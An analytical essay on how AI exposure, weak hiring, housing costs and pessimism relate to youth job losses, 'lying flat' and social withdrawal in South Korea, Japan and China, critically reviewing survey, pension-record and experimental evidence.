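Genda and colleagues' method would miss most of an AI shock. New software reaches Hokkaido and Tokyo at the same time, so the year effects in their equation would remove its impact. Economists therefore compare occupations instead of regions. A widely used index measures each occupation's exposure, meaning how much the abilities it requires overlap with what AI can do. A second index estimates complementarity, or how well the nature of the job protects a worker from replacement. Surgeons and clerks may both score high on exposure, but clerks have much less protection.

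Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming the Future*, applied both indexes to South Korea. About half of all jobs were highly exposed, and 27% were highly exposed with little protection. Young workers were more exposed than older ones, largely because more of them had been to university. High exposure does not mean that firms use AI, however. In 2022, only 4.3% of firms in the country's business survey used it, though the share was 18% in information and communications.

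The Bank of Korea used pension records covering about 16 million people to track employment by age and industry. Asia Business Daily summarized the bank's two reports in *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder* (2025) and *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026).

| Change in jobs | July 2022 to July 2025 | July 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–29, all industries | −211,000 | −285,000 |
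| Ages 15–29, highly exposed industries | −208,000 | −268,000 |
| Ages 50–59, all industries | +209,000 | +230,000 |
| Ages 50–59, highly exposed industries | +146,000 | +173,000 |

Over the four years, 94% of the lost youth jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. In the first three years, youth employment fell by 11.2% in computer programming and related services, 20.4% in publishing and 23.8% in information services such as web hosting. Health care and education are also exposed, but their youth employment did not fall, which the Bank attributes to high complementarity with AI. In 2026 it added that youth job losses were larger in industries where AI automates tasks and smaller where people use it as an aid.

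The growth among people in their fifties is the best evidence in the set, because older programmers would normally lose their jobs too in a software slump. The Bank's explanation is that junior staff do more of the work that can be learned from manuals and books, which AI handles well, while senior staff supply judgment, coordination and contact with clients. But the figures are counts of people in jobs, so a programmer who turned fifty during the period moved into the older group without being hired. The same pattern would also appear if firms preferred experienced applicants for reasons other than AI.

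The 94% is less decisive than it sounds because it is a share of the net loss. Industries with low exposure lost only 17,000 youth jobs on net, but they could have lost many more in construction and gained most of them back in services. Asia Business Daily's *Youth Job Market Tightens Further* (2026) reported that construction and manufacturing have been shedding workers of all ages for more than a year.

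The timing also fits poorly with a simple AI story. Subtracting the first report's figures from the second's gives a loss of 74,000 youth jobs over the last eleven months, 60,000 of them in exposed industries. Those industries were therefore losing about 65,000 youth jobs a year, slightly fewer than the 69,000 a year of the first three years, even though AI systems had become far more capable. This estimate is rough, since the Bank may have revised its data or its list of industries between reports. The monthly labor survey, which includes workers the pension system misses, suggests instead that losses are speeding up. In July 2026 it recorded 74,517 fewer young workers in information and communications than a year earlier, the steepest drop since 2014, according to The Korea Times' *Young Korean workers hit hardest as AI automation slashes jobs* (2026). A household survey is noisy for one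 age group in one industry, but the two sources differ enough to leave open whether the losses are speeding up.

The hiring data are more consistent. People aged 15 to 29 made up 36.9% of new hires in 2014–2019 and 29.3% in 2024–2026, partly because the age group is shrinking. Unemployment among young people with four-year degrees is now 7.0%, compared with 5.4% among those with less education. The two rates used to be about the same. The shrinking age group does not account for this gap, which is hard to explain without some change in demand for the work that graduates do.

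The Bank does not blame AI alone. Oh Samil, who leads its employment research, also cited a return to normal after firms hired too many people following the pandemic, the spread of remote work, a long-standing preference for experienced staff, and the decline of in-house training. Oh thinks these changes were already happening and AI sped them up. Oh also doubts that the fall must continue, because young people use AI the most and firms that stop training juniors will eventually run out of seniors. These points seem right, but the Bank has not said how much of the 285,000 it attributes to each cause.

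Korea's National Assembly Budget Office found that youth hiring in exposed occupations had fallen in routine clerical posts and risen in highly skilled professional ones, according to Financial News' *Job Upheaval Triggered by AI, Flexibility Needed to Boost Market Resilience* (2026). The Bank had found an 8.8% fall in youth jobs in professional services such as law and accounting. Both findings can be true if law firms are hiring fewer assistants and more specialists.

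Evidence from elsewhere is just as divided. *AI is having ‘a significant and disproportionate’ effect on young workers’ job* (2026), from the Loeb Center, Amherst College's careers office, summarizes an American study of young workers in roles exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 13% between 2022 and 2026, mainly because firms created fewer entry-level posts rather than dismissing people. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* reviewed other work in which such effects shrink after researchers allow for remote work, one of the rival causes on Oh's list. In the euro area, *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand* (Chaloupka and Dias da Silva, 2026) describes a recent deterioration in young people's job prospects while overall demand for labor was weakening. The effects of AI and weak demand are as hard to separate there as in South Korea. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the labour market* covered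 its member countries, with particular attention to South Korea, and found little sign that AI had reduced the total number of jobs, though it affected some groups more than others. This does not contradict the Bank's findings, because total employment can hold steady while employers replace beginners with experienced workers.

AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring in office and technical work, though nobody has established by how much. It is less clear whether this has led young people to withdraw from work. Kim Yeon-jae reports that people with two-year degrees or less make up about 60% of resting young South Koreans, and workers with that much education hold the jobs in which AI has so far saved the least time. The Bank estimated the saving at 0.8% of working hours for high school graduates and 5.0% for people with four-year degrees. The number of resting graduates is growing,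 so the overlap between resting youth and workers affected by AI may grow too. Yet the number of young people resting fell during 2026, seemingly because many went back to studying, while the number of young workers in information and communications kept shrinking. Young people seem to respond to a shortage of graduate jobs first by competing harder for those that remain.

Labor shortages could soften the effect. 房 (2026) argues in *AIと韓国労働市場の変化* that replacing labor with AI is by no means a bad thing in a country whose working-age population is shrinking as fast as South Korea's. That may be true for the economy as a whole, but it does little to help a 25-year-old if AI takes over a junior analyst's work and the unfilled jobs are in nursing homes and shipyards.

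### Japan's labor shortage as a test

If weak demand for labor makes young people withdraw from work, strong demand should bring them back. Japan offers an approximate test of this. By the late 2010s, employers were short of workers because there were fewer young people, and firms competed hard for young manual workers. By then the government was treating the ice-age generation as an untapped source of labor.

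Kondo found that the last three cohorts in the data, who left school around 2011 to 2013, had much higher employment than the cohorts just before them, and linked this to the labor shortage. Large numbers of the ice-age generation also moved into regular jobs, so a tight labor market can draw people out of casual work and joblessness, even in middle age.

It did not visibly reduce seclusion. The Cabinet Office's estimate for people under 40 was higher in 2022 than in 2015, although the age group had shrunk. Excluding the roughly one in five who linked their seclusion to the pandemic would lower the 2022 figure to about 480,000, compared with 541,000 in 2015. The samples were too small to reliably detect a modest fall or rise, but a fall by half would probably have shown up.

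One defense of the demand explanation is that withdrawal persists once it begins. Someone who withdrew in 2001 after fifty rejections might not notice that firms were hiring again in 2018, or might no longer be able to face an interview. This can explain withdrawal among people in their forties but not among the younger group, because most people under 40 in 2022 had left school after the employment ice age ended.

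Kondo's results offer a better defense. Unemployment fell after 2004, but jobs and pay for new leavers barely improved for years, so young people may have faced a poor job market even while national figures looked healthy. South Korea looks similar. The Bank of Korea judged that overall employment conditions for the young had improved since the early to mid-2010s, yet resting rose sharply after 2019. The unemployment rate doesn't measure the quality of jobs or how long people wait for a good one. This rescues part of the argument, but it widens "weak demand" to mean "too few good jobs", which would describe almost any labor market.

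The case that weak hiring causes seclusion is weaker still. Among Japanese people under 40, missing school was a more common reason for seclusion than leaving a job, and people who withdrew while still at school cannot have done so because employers turned them down.

No study of the ice age discussed here follows the same people from leaving school into seclusion. The labor force surveys do not record how often people go out, and the seclusion surveys find too few secluded people to compare graduating years. Comparing age groups provides a crude check. People who left school during the ice age were roughly 36 to 52 years old in 2022. If entering a weak job market had been a major cause of seclusion, people over 40 should have had a clearly higher rate than younger people, and they did not. But the older group also includes the bubble generation, who entered a stronger job market, and this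 would dilute any effect. The check therefore rules out only a large effect.

Labor demand therefore explains much about who lacks secure work, some about who is resting, and little about who stays in their room. A forecaster who expects AI to cut hiring can use these studies to predict more insecure jobs, longer job searches and more young people outside the labor force, but the studies provide no comparable basis for predicting mass seclusion.

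### Why some withdraw and others do not

Japanese men without college who left school when unemployment was one percentage point higher were three percentage points less likely to have a job. In a group of 100 such men, three more were out of work and the other 97 had the same employment status they would have had anyway. Even if the effect were three times as large in a deep recession, it would not change the employment status of more than 90 of them. The estimate measures how many men drop out because of the recession, but not which ones, or why they drop out when others facing the same employers in the same year do not.

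Average pay losses also don't show how the losses were spread. A 6% loss could mean that everyone earned 6% less, or that one man in ten lost 60% of his pay. Losses were larger near the bottom, which suggests an uneven spread, with schooling as one dividing line. In South Korea, Kim Moon-gil and colleagues (2024) found in *청년 이행경로 변화의 파급효과와 인구사회정책적 함의* that poverty and low education delayed young people's moves into work, out of the parental home and into marriage. These delays were associated with worse mental health, on average.

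That result seems to conflict with the idea that young people withdraw from work when their parents can support them, which would make children of better-off families the slowest to start work. But the study measured delay from any cause, so slow starters from poor families may have been searching the whole time, while those from better-off families may not have been looking. To settle the question, researchers would need to know what parents earn, what they are willing to pay for, and whether the child had stopped looking.

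Labor surveys usually record age, sex, schooling, region, work and pay, but not bullying, depression, a sick parent or friendships, any of which might affect how a person responds to repeated rejection. Poor health can also cause job loss or result from it, and a single survey cannot show which came first. The Japanese entry studies leave out women to avoid complications from marriage and childbearing, so their results cannot explain why young women withdraw.

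These study designs also don't detect people who limit their effort at work. In Kondo's data, a Japanese man who took a regular job in 2010 and has done the minimum ever since counts as a success.

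## Attitude surveys and experiments: what happens when effort seems not to pay

Labor surveys record whether people work, but not what they expect to gain from working harder. Researchers study those expectations by asking people whether they think effort is rewarded, or by changing what people believe about it and seeing how their answers or behavior change.

### A model of the choice

The formula in the opening section combined the value of a good job and the value of life without striving in a single term, *V*. Measuring the two separately shows which of them has changed. Let *G* be the gain if effort succeeds and *s* the value of life without striving, known as the outside option. With *p* as the chance that effort succeeds and *c* again as its cost, a person strives if

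*p* × *G* − *c* > *s*

Suppose a graduate rates everything in points. A good job is worth 100, the chance of getting it is 0.5, the effort subtracts 20, and living at home without trying is worth 20. Trying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 points, which is more than 20, so the graduate tries. Any of the changes below would reverse that decision.

| Change | Value of striving | Value of not striving | Outcome |
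|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | Strives, with 30 points |
| Chance of success falls to 0.3 | 10 | 20 | Withdraws, with 20 points |
| Value of the job falls to 60 | 10 | 20 | Withdraws, with 20 points |
| Value of life at home rises to 35 | 30 | 35 | Withdraws, with 35 points |

A labor survey would record the same withdrawal in all three cases. The graduate whose chances have fallen still wants the job and is likely to feel shut out, and more openings or fairer recruitment would help. If the job has lost its value, perhaps because the salary no longer buys a home, the graduate is likely to feel indifferent. Better pay or cheaper housing might help, but more openings of the same kind would change little. The graduate whose life at home has improved is better off than before and may be content, and the wellbeing studies can help to check this. A government could push this person back into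 the competition by cutting the value of life at home to 25 points, but the graduate would then have 30 points instead of 35.

The formula assumes that a person who tries and fails has nothing to fall back on, but many people who fail an exam can still live with their parents. If the graduate keeps the outside option after failing, they strive when *p* × (*G* − *s*) > *c*, the formula from the opening section with *G* − *s* in place of *V*. Life at home would then have to be worth 60 points, rather than 30, before the graduate stopped trying. Having comfortable parents may therefore lead graduates to spend more years preparing for exams rather than more years idle, because failing leaves them less badly off.

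Both versions assume that people respond to the return to effort. But people might instead stop working once they reach a fixed income, so better pay would make them work less. Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026), in *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, tested this in Sweden with sellers who choose their own hours. During one issue, a randomly chosen group received a 25% bonus on each copy sold through a mobile payment system that handles about 80% of sales. They sold more papers, worked longer and took fewer days off than the other sellers. Beliefs matter much more for a student deciding whether to compete for a career, who has to guess both *p* and *G* years ahead, than for these sellers, who knew exactly what an extra copy would earn them.

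### Belief that effort pays

Harvard sociologist Martin Whyte and colleagues surveyed Chinese adults about inequality in 2004, 2009 and 2014. Most respondents thought people were rich or poor because of their own ability and effort. Whyte repeated the questions in 2023 with Scott Rozelle and Michael Alisky of Stanford University. *Is It Me or the Economic System?*, an article by Mazzocco and Kennedy for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how much opinion had changed.

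| Belief | Earlier | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort is always rewarded in our country | 62% (2004) | 28% |
| Being rich or poor is *not* a person's own responsibility | 25% (2004) | 48% |
| Lack of ability is an important cause of poverty | Over 60% (2014) | 31% |
| Lack of effort is an important cause of poverty | Over 60% (2014) | 33% |

The fall from 62% to 28% does not mean that most Chinese people now think effort is useless. Whyte told Feng in *Perceptions of 'making it big' have waned in China, survey shows* that 31.3% of the 2023 respondents disagreed with the statement, which leaves about 41% who took neither side. Someone who thinks effort usually pays could also reasonably disagree, because the statement includes the word "always".

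The survey method also changed. Interviewers visited people in person for the first three surveys, which had between 2,500 and 3,300 respondents each, but in 2023 people answered through an online app. People may give an interviewer the answer that seems proper, which in China may well be that the system is fair. When they answer alone on a phone, they may be franker, or they may hurry and tap the middle option. This change alone could explain part of the 34-point fall.

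To make the surveys comparable, Whyte and colleagues weighted every sample to match the census by province, age, gender and education, and dropped people aged 18 to 19 and 61 to 70 from the older data. They also ran the online survey three times in 2023, with about 33,000 responses in total. Weighting can correct a sample that has too many graduates, and repeating the survey guards against a fluke in one month. Neither corrects for a bias that all three rounds share, such as app users being unusual in ways the census does not record. A small in-person survey in the same year would have measured the effect of the survey method directly.

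The change in how people ranked the causes of poverty is some evidence that their opinions shifted. Unequal opportunity rose from fifth place to first, and an unfair economic structure rose from ninth to third. If people were merely less inclined to agree with statements online, every cause would have lost support and the order would have stayed roughly the same. Reluctance to criticize the system in front of an interviewer could produce this pattern, but it would have to be very strong to explain all of it. The belief that effort pays probably weakened a great deal, though nobody can say exactly how much.

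Nobody asked these questions between 2014 and 2023, so a slow decline and a sudden one would look the same. The 2023 surveys came soon after China ended its strict pandemic controls. Ren Mu, who teaches international affairs at Texas A&M University, told Feng that the pandemic had made people painfully aware of an inequality that was already severe. *Getting Ahead in Today's China*, the paper in which Whyte's team presents the surveys, also found lower expectations of income growth. In the model's terms, people had lowered their estimates of both the chance that effort succeeds and the gain from success.

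These samples covered adults aged 20 to 60, so they do not show what young people in particular think. *Behind "Lying Flat"* (Shan and Chua, 2025), a brief from the East Asian Institute in Singapore, compared generations over several waves of opinion surveys. Younger Chinese were less likely to see work as a social duty, placed more value on leisure, and were more likely to doubt that competition is good or that hard work and intelligence bring rewards. Repeated surveys help separate generational change from the effects of age. People aged 25 may value leisure more than 50-year-olds do simply because they are young, but if they also value it more than 25-year-olds did in an earlier wave, attitudes have changed.

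Shan and Chua conclude that lying flat reflects a long shift in values rather than a reaction to recent shocks, which would make it harder to reverse than a mood left over from the pandemic. But they found that younger people still thought they could improve their lives, and put more weight on their own ability than on help from the government. Someone with that outlook might stop competing where the system seems rigged and work hard at something else.

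Young South Koreans are also pessimistic about their country. In a government survey described in The Korea Times' *62% of young Koreans expect country to be worse off* (2026), more than six in ten expected economic and social conditions to be worse in 20 years. This doesn't show that they think effort is pointless, since a person who expects the economy to decline may study harder for a secure government post.

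### Experiments on inequality and lying flat

Surveys can show that people who doubt the system also lose interest in striving, but not that the doubt comes first. To test which comes first, Mao, Yang and Tian (2025) ran six studies in mainland China, four of them experiments, and reported them in *Wanting Success Yet Wanting to "Lie Flat"*. They measured the tendency to lie flat by asking people to rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 7, including one about having no goals in life or study worth pursuing. They used a similar scale for the desire for wealth and status. In the table, *r* is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

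| Study | Participants | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217 students | Questionnaire | The more inequality people saw, the more they wanted status (*r* = 0.26) and the more they tended to lie flat (*r* = 0.14) |
| 2 | 600 adults, not students | Questionnaire | The same pattern (*r* = 0.12 and 0.16) |
| 3 | 116 students | Read a passage saying that wealth was shared equally or unequally | Desire for status 0.48 points higher after the "unequal" passage |
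| 4a | 148 students | The same passages | Lying flat 0.61 points higher after the "unequal" passage |
| 4b | 250 adults, not students | Imagined living in a made-up society, equal or unequal | Lying flat 0.29 points higher in the unequal society |
| 5 | 300 adults | Read made-up news saying that moving up in society was easy or hard | Lying flat 0.29 points lower after the "easy" news |

Perceiving inequality thus made people want success more but feel less like working for it. Mao and colleagues explain the two effects separately. Inequality makes people anxious about their rank, which makes them want wealth and status. It also makes them feel that they have little control over their lives, so they see less reason to try. The second explanation draws on research into learned helplessness, in which repeated failure teaches people and animals that nothing they do makes a difference.

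To test the role of control, the psychologists estimated how much of the effect on lying flat disappeared when they compared people with the same sense of control. In Study 4a, 0.23 of the 0.61 points disappeared, a little over a third. In Study 4b, the effect through control was 0.89 points, about three times the total effect of 0.29, because another effect of 0.60 points ran in the opposite direction. Among people who felt equally in control, those in the unequal society were less inclined to lie flat.

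The formula suggests one reason, which is that a wide gap between rich and poor lowers people's confidence that they can succeed but also raises the prize for those who do. If confidence stays the same, a bigger prize should produce more effort. But the remaining effect in Study 4a had the opposite sign, so this explanation needs a further test. The comparison in Study 4b is also fragile because the two groups' sense of control differed by 1.78 points on the seven-point scale, which leaves fewer people with similar scores to compare.

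Study 5 comes closest to changing *p* directly, and it supports the idea that people who believe they can rise are less inclined to lie flat. Reading that moving up was easy, rather than hard, also weakened the link between perceived inequality and loss of control, from 0.43 points of control lost per point of inequality to 0.21. The path from inequality through control to lying flat was about half as strong in the group that read it was easy. However, the overall link between inequality and lying flat did not differ reliably between the groups. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a replication.

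The effects are modest. In Study 4b, the 95% range for the total effect was −0.01 to 0.58, which barely includes zero. The correlations in Studies 1 and 2 mean that perceived inequality accounts for about 2 or 3% of the differences in lying flat between people. The students in Study 1 scored 2.08 out of 7 on average, so most of them disagreed with the statements, and a half-point increase would make a typical student disagree only slightly less.

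Studies 3 and 4a also lost about a third of their participants, mostly because those people failed a question about the passage they had read. Random assignment makes two groups alike only if the same kinds of people drop out of both. In Study 4a, the remaining groups differed somewhat in family income. The psychologists adjusted for this but could not adjust for differences they had not measured.

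The role of control is also uncertain, because none of the experiments changed it separately. Participants rated their sense of control and their wish to lie flat within a few minutes of each other. A person with depression might well report little control and no goals, so the strong correlation between sense of control and the wish to lie flat in Study 2 (−0.45) may partly reflect mood. Shan and Chua's young people doubted the rewards of hard work but trusted their own ability, which suggests that helplessness is not the only reason people lie flat.

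### Housing and effort

For many young people, a home was once the main thing a good salary could buy. Park (2026), in *Young Koreans' homeownership falls to record low, widening generational gap*, reports that the ownership rate among South Koreans aged 39 and under has fallen to a record low of 27.7%. Kim Yun-tae (김윤태, 2026), a professor of public policy at Korea University, calculated that the richest fifth of households headed by people in their twenties and thirties had about 40 times the net assets of the poorest fifth, and named inheritance and gifts as the decisive cause. If that is right, working harder does much less for a young person's chance of owning a home than having wealthy parents does.

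*"Giving Up"* (Lee and Yoo, 2025) presents a model of saving, work and home buying over a lifetime, matched to US data. As the chance of ever owning a home falls, people in the model spend more of what they have, work less hard and take bigger financial risks. The model also projects that Americans born in the 1990s will retire with a home ownership rate about 9.6 percentage points below their parents'.

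The survey evidence points the same way. In *The housing crisis is also a crisis of hopelessness*, Ma (2025) reports that between 4% and 6% of renters with a net worth under $300,000 admit to low effort at work. That is about twice the share among homeowners, but the gap is only two or three percentage points. The cause could also run the other way, since people who put little into their jobs tend to earn less and are less able to buy a home. The lifetime model can't rule this out, because the link between hope and effort is built into how its households make decisions.

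Lee and Yoo's proposed remedy depends on a threshold like the one in the effort model. With the graduate's starting numbers, striving is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.4. Help that raises someone's chance from 0.38 to 0.42 therefore changes what they do, but an equal increase would not change the behavior of someone at 0.10 or 0.80. Lee and Yoo found that a subsidy for young renters just below the threshold produced 3.2 times the welfare gain of an equal payment to everyone, and 10.3 times that of a payment to the poorest tenth. A government would struggle to identify who is near the threshold, because it cannot observe how hopeful people are.

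*Housing Booms and Shirking* (Gu, He and Qian, 2018) gives a sharper test because it measured what people did. It used the time stamps of 9.3 million credit card payments by over 200,000 people in China in 2008 and 2009 to see who was running personal errands during working hours. When a plot of land in Shanghai, Hangzhou or Xiamen sold for a national record price, local house prices rose quickly, and nobody could have predicted exactly when or where such a sale would happen. After these sales, the chance that a worker in those cities made a personal payment during working hours rose by 1.7 percentage points from 21.3%, an increase of about 8%. There was no such change in neighboring cities, or among people in the same cities who did not work.

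Homeowners accounted for the whole increase, and those with several homes responded most. They had become richer, which in the model is a rise in *s*. Renters had become poorer relative to the homes they might want to buy. If losing hope of ownership makes people slack off, renters should have started running more errands at work, but they did not. This counts against the simplest version of "giving up" but does not refute it, because the study followed people for a year at most, during fast growth, when Chinese renters might still have expected to catch up. The renters in the study also had jobs and credit cards, so they were probably among the more hopeful.

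Other studies confirm that windfalls make some people work less, but offer little evidence about young people who are priced out of housing. *Housing Wealth and Labor Supply*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that a 1% rise in housing wealth lowered women's participation in the labor force by about 0.1 percentage points and had no significant effect on men's. *Labor supply response to house price shocks* (Hamaaki and Iwata, 2023) found that when prices in Japan rose by 10%, only owners aged 60 and over cut their hours, women by 14 minutes a week and men by 21. The study left out people under 40 because most of them rent, so it can't show whether high prices discourage young renters from working.

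In the closest Korean study, *Parental Housing Wealth, Job Search, and Labor Market Outcomes*, Park (2024) found that when the value of their parents' homes rose by 10%, graduates were 5.3 to 5.6 percentage points less likely to have ever looked for a job. Those who did look took about a month longer, though this estimate is imprecise. Better-off graduates spent much of the delay on further degrees, while those from poorer families spent much of it preparing for exams. Neither group ended up in better jobs. This fits the version of the formula in which people can fall back on their parents after failing, but the evidence is weak, as Park acknowledges. The sample also included only graduates who still lived with their parents three or four years after leaving college.

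### Do the answers predict leaving work?

None of the attitude surveys or inequality experiments followed the same people to see who later stopped working. Whyte's surveys sampled new people in each round, and Mao and colleagues questioned each participant once. The evidence linking pessimism to withdrawal is therefore indirect.

Pessimism is far more common than withdrawal from work. In a 2024 Harris Poll cited by Fortune (2025), 46% of Gen Z Americans agreed that they would never be able to afford a home they loved, however hard they worked. Yet even among renters with little wealth, only 4% to 6% admitted to low effort at work. These figures come from surveys of different people, and some respondents no doubt hid their low effort. But even if the true share were three times as large, most people who thought they could never afford such a home would still be working normally.

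Pessimism can make young people more likely to withdraw from work and still be a poor forecast of how many will. Suppose that 40 of every 100 young people are pessimists, that 5 of the 100 withdraw, and that pessimists are three times as likely to withdraw as the others. About 8% of the pessimists would then withdraw, compared with just under 3% of everyone else. Two-thirds of those who withdrew would be pessimists, so pessimism would look like the explanation to a researcher who interviewed only them. Yet 92% of pessimists would not withdraw, and a forecaster who used the share of pessimists to predict withdrawal would overestimate it by a factor of eight.

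Pessimism and withdrawal from work can diverge widely, as they did in South Korea in 2026. Most young people expected the country to decline and home ownership was at a record low, but the number of young people resting fell, seemingly because many returned to studying.

Pessimism could also be an excuse, since blaming an unfair system is more comfortable than admitting to a failed exam or a lack of motivation. One of the computing students quoted in the opening section suspected classmates of this. If it were the main reason for the answers, pessimism should be concentrated among people who have withdrawn or failed, but in China it was much more widespread. Only 28% of adults agreed that effort is always rewarded, and most adults in the surveyed age range work, so few of them had any withdrawal to excuse. The share who thought their family's finances had worsened also grew in every income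 bracket.

Pessimism is harder to interpret among people who have already withdrawn. Someone who has sent off fifty applications without success has real evidence about *p* and may have stopped looking because of it. Someone who left a job because of illness may have become gloomy afterwards. Both could give the same survey answers. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask students what they expect before they enter the labor market, then see whether the most pessimistic were more likely to leave it than others with similar grades, health and local job openings.

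In Study 5, a short piece of invented news changed how much people said they wanted to strive, so their answers are not only after-the-fact excuses. In the street-paper trial, a real change in the return on work changed how much people worked. No experiment here connects the two findings by changing what young people believe about their prospects and then measuring how many jobs they apply for.

That gap matters for AI because people can hear that a skill has lost its value long before employers stop paying for it. If beliefs drive behavior, students could abandon a field because of headlines, with no early warning in employment data. If people respond mainly to their own rejections and wages, withdrawal should follow the labor market, probably with a delay. The Korean figures for 2026 and the findings on Chinese renters fit the second possibility better, though neither study was designed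 to test it.

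## Wellbeing studies: whether people who withdraw are worse off

In the previous section's model, people withdraw when life without striving looks better to them than the struggle for a good job. If they are right, withdrawing leaves them better off than carrying on would have. Defenders of lying flat make this case on Chinese forums, calling it a free choice that relieves pressure and anxiety. Most Chinese scholars who write about it disagree, arguing that people who give up their goals lose enthusiasm for life and miss chances to grow, and so end up less satisfied.

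Both claims could be true of the same person, if relief comes in the first months and regret in the third year, or they could be true of different people. *Why People "Lie Flat"* distinguishes an active form, in which someone deliberately wants less and looks for satisfaction elsewhere, from a passive form marked by hopelessness and a lack of purpose. It predicts that the active form raises wellbeing and the passive form lowers it. The claim about the active form is mostly a hypothesis. The paper's most direct support for it is an interview with someone who owned a home outright, had no car and reported living happily in a household of two on 20,000 yuan a year.

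Almost all the research compares people who have withdrawn from work with people who have not, so it doesn't show whether those who withdrew would be happier if they went back. Someone who left a job with twelve-hour days may be less satisfied than the average worker but more satisfied than they were in that job.

### Lying flat among students

*Does "Lying Flat" Lead to Greater Life Satisfaction?* (*Behavioral Sciences*, 2025) is the most direct test. In this study, 960 undergraduates at two Beijing institutions, one prestigious and one ordinary, rated six statements about lying flat and two about their satisfaction with life. Those who scored higher on lying flat tended to be less satisfied (*r* = −0.447). Sex, age, social status and type of institution together explained 5.6% of the variation in satisfaction, and adding lying flat raised this to 25.2%.

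That is a strong link for a survey of this kind, but the questions may create part of it. A student in low spirits would probably report both having no goals and being dissatisfied. The researchers acknowledge that their scale may overlap with apathy and learned helplessness. It also covers only the passive form of lying flat, so a student who had happily decided to do the minimum and spend more time fishing would score very low. Only 11.1% of the students scored high enough to count as likely to lie flat, so much of the correlation comes from differences among the rest.

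To find out which came first, the researchers questioned 109 students at one university twice, a month apart. They used cross-lagged analysis, which estimates two equations together (error terms left out here):

satisfaction in month 2 = *a* × satisfaction in month 1 + *b* × lying flat in month 1

lying flat in month 2 = *c* × lying flat in month 1 + *d* × satisfaction in month 1

The term with *a* accounts for how satisfied students were to begin with, so *b* measures whether lying flat predicts later satisfaction beyond that. If *b* is large and *d* is close to zero, lying flat seems to come first. The estimates were −0.404 for *b* and 0.117 for *d*, and the estimate for *d* was small enough to be chance. Among students who started out equally satisfied, those who scored one standard deviation higher on lying flat in the first month were therefore about 0.4 standard deviations less satisfied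 in the second.

The method cannot separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people, a known weakness that Ye, Fong and Yip (2026) explain in *Longitudinal Relations Between Internet Gaming Disorder Symptoms, Depressive Symptoms, and Hikikomori Symptoms*. Suppose some students are gloomy by temperament, and the gloom makes them both aimless and dissatisfied. Satisfaction in any one week is a poor guide to temperament, because a student may have just failed a test or fallen in love. The lying-flat score then adds information about the student's usual mood, so it will predict next month's satisfaction even if lying flat has no effect on satisfaction.

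The students' results fit this worry rather well. Lying-flat scores were very stable from one month to the next (*c* = 0.818), as a temperament would be, while satisfaction was much less stable (*a* = 0.382). Oddly, the estimates also imply that lying flat in the first month correlated at about −0.5 with satisfaction a month later, although the two correlated at only about −0.3 when students reported them at the same time. Lying flat may take a month to lower satisfaction, but with 109 students an unstable estimate is at least as likely an explanation.

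Every participant in both surveys was a student who still had classes and classmates. None had been chosen for having left work, so the findings concern an attitude and provide little evidence about unemployment or seclusion. *Why People "Lie Flat"* describes the only experiment on the question, in which an inspirational video reduced passive lying flat and improved wellbeing. The result doesn't show that lying flat less caused the improvement, because a video can lift a person's mood directly, and mood affects both scores.

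### Lying flat across Chinese provinces

Cui, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Impact of “Lying Flat” on Mental Health*, compared 31 Chinese provinces and regions instead of individual people, using posts from 2010 to 2021 on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. They measured lying flat as the share of all words in a province's posts that appeared on a list of 27 words about giving up competition and wanting little. To check the list, three graduate students rated how much lying flat 41 texts expressed. The ratings correlated with the word counts at 0.414, so the counts explained about 17% of the variation in the ratings.

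The outcomes also came from the posts. The study used another word list as a proxy for suicide risk, and machine-learning models to estimate life satisfaction and psychological wellbeing from the way people wrote. Nobody asked the users how they felt, and the study did not use records of deaths.

The simple correlations surprised Cui and colleagues. Greater use of lying-flat words correlated with higher estimated life satisfaction (*r* = 0.31) and wellbeing (*r* = 0.52), and with lower suicide risk on 12 of 13 measures. The researchers then added province and year effects, like those Genda and colleagues used for regional pay in Japan, and controlled for prices, unemployment and population. After these adjustments, greater use of lying-flat words was associated with lower satisfaction and wellbeing, and with more words about suicidal thoughts, hopelessness and emotional pain. It was also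 associated with fewer words about stress, as defenders of lying flat would predict.

A reversal like this can be legitimate, because online language changed a great deal over twelve years and rich provinces differ from poor ones in ways unrelated to lying flat. But the conclusion then depends entirely on the adjustment, which leaves only small differences among 372 province-years.

Cui and colleagues conclude that lying flat raises suicide risk, but their data cannot support that. Even a perfect provincial estimate would not show that lying flat makes anyone unhappy. In a province of 100 people, for example, a factory might cut its staff. Ten people lose their jobs, joke online about lying flat and feel fine, while twenty others keep their jobs, fear losing them and write gloomy posts. Lying-flat words and gloom would then rise together in the provincial figures, although nobody who lay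 flat became unhappy. Statisticians call this kind of mistaken inference from groups to individuals the ecological fallacy. Lying flat also acquired its present meaning only in 2021, the last year of the data, so for most of the period the word list was picking up older expressions for similar moods.

### Seclusion and isolation in South Korea

Young people in seclusion report far worse lives than students who feel like lying flat, but the most alarming figures come from the weakest samples.

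| Survey | How it found people | Withdrawn or isolated | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry, 2023 | Largely people who came forward | 75.4% had thought about suicide | 2.3% |
| Government survey of ages 9 to 24, published 2025 | Largely people who came forward | Life satisfaction 4.76 out of 10 | 7.35 |
| Study led by Kim Seong-a, 2023 | Survey used to estimate how many young people are isolated | 17.2% very dissatisfied with life | 4.7% |
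| National youth survey, 2022, ages 19 to 34 | Random sample, interviewed in person | 63.9% felt they needed mental health care | 50.5% |

The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Joohee Kim, Director of the Seoul Youth Resilience Center* repeated the health ministry's figures in 2026, along with the finding that 26.7% had attempted suicide. Taken at face value, the comparison implies that suicidal thoughts are more than thirty times as common among isolated youth as among young people in general. But people in distress have more reason to answer a survey about isolation, especially one that might lead to help, and the two percentages may not cover the same period. The survey is better evidence that many thousands of young people are in serious trouble than of how isolated youth are doing on average. New England News Collaborative (2024) reported that about 12,000 respondents were at risk,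 of whom 504 did not leave their rooms.

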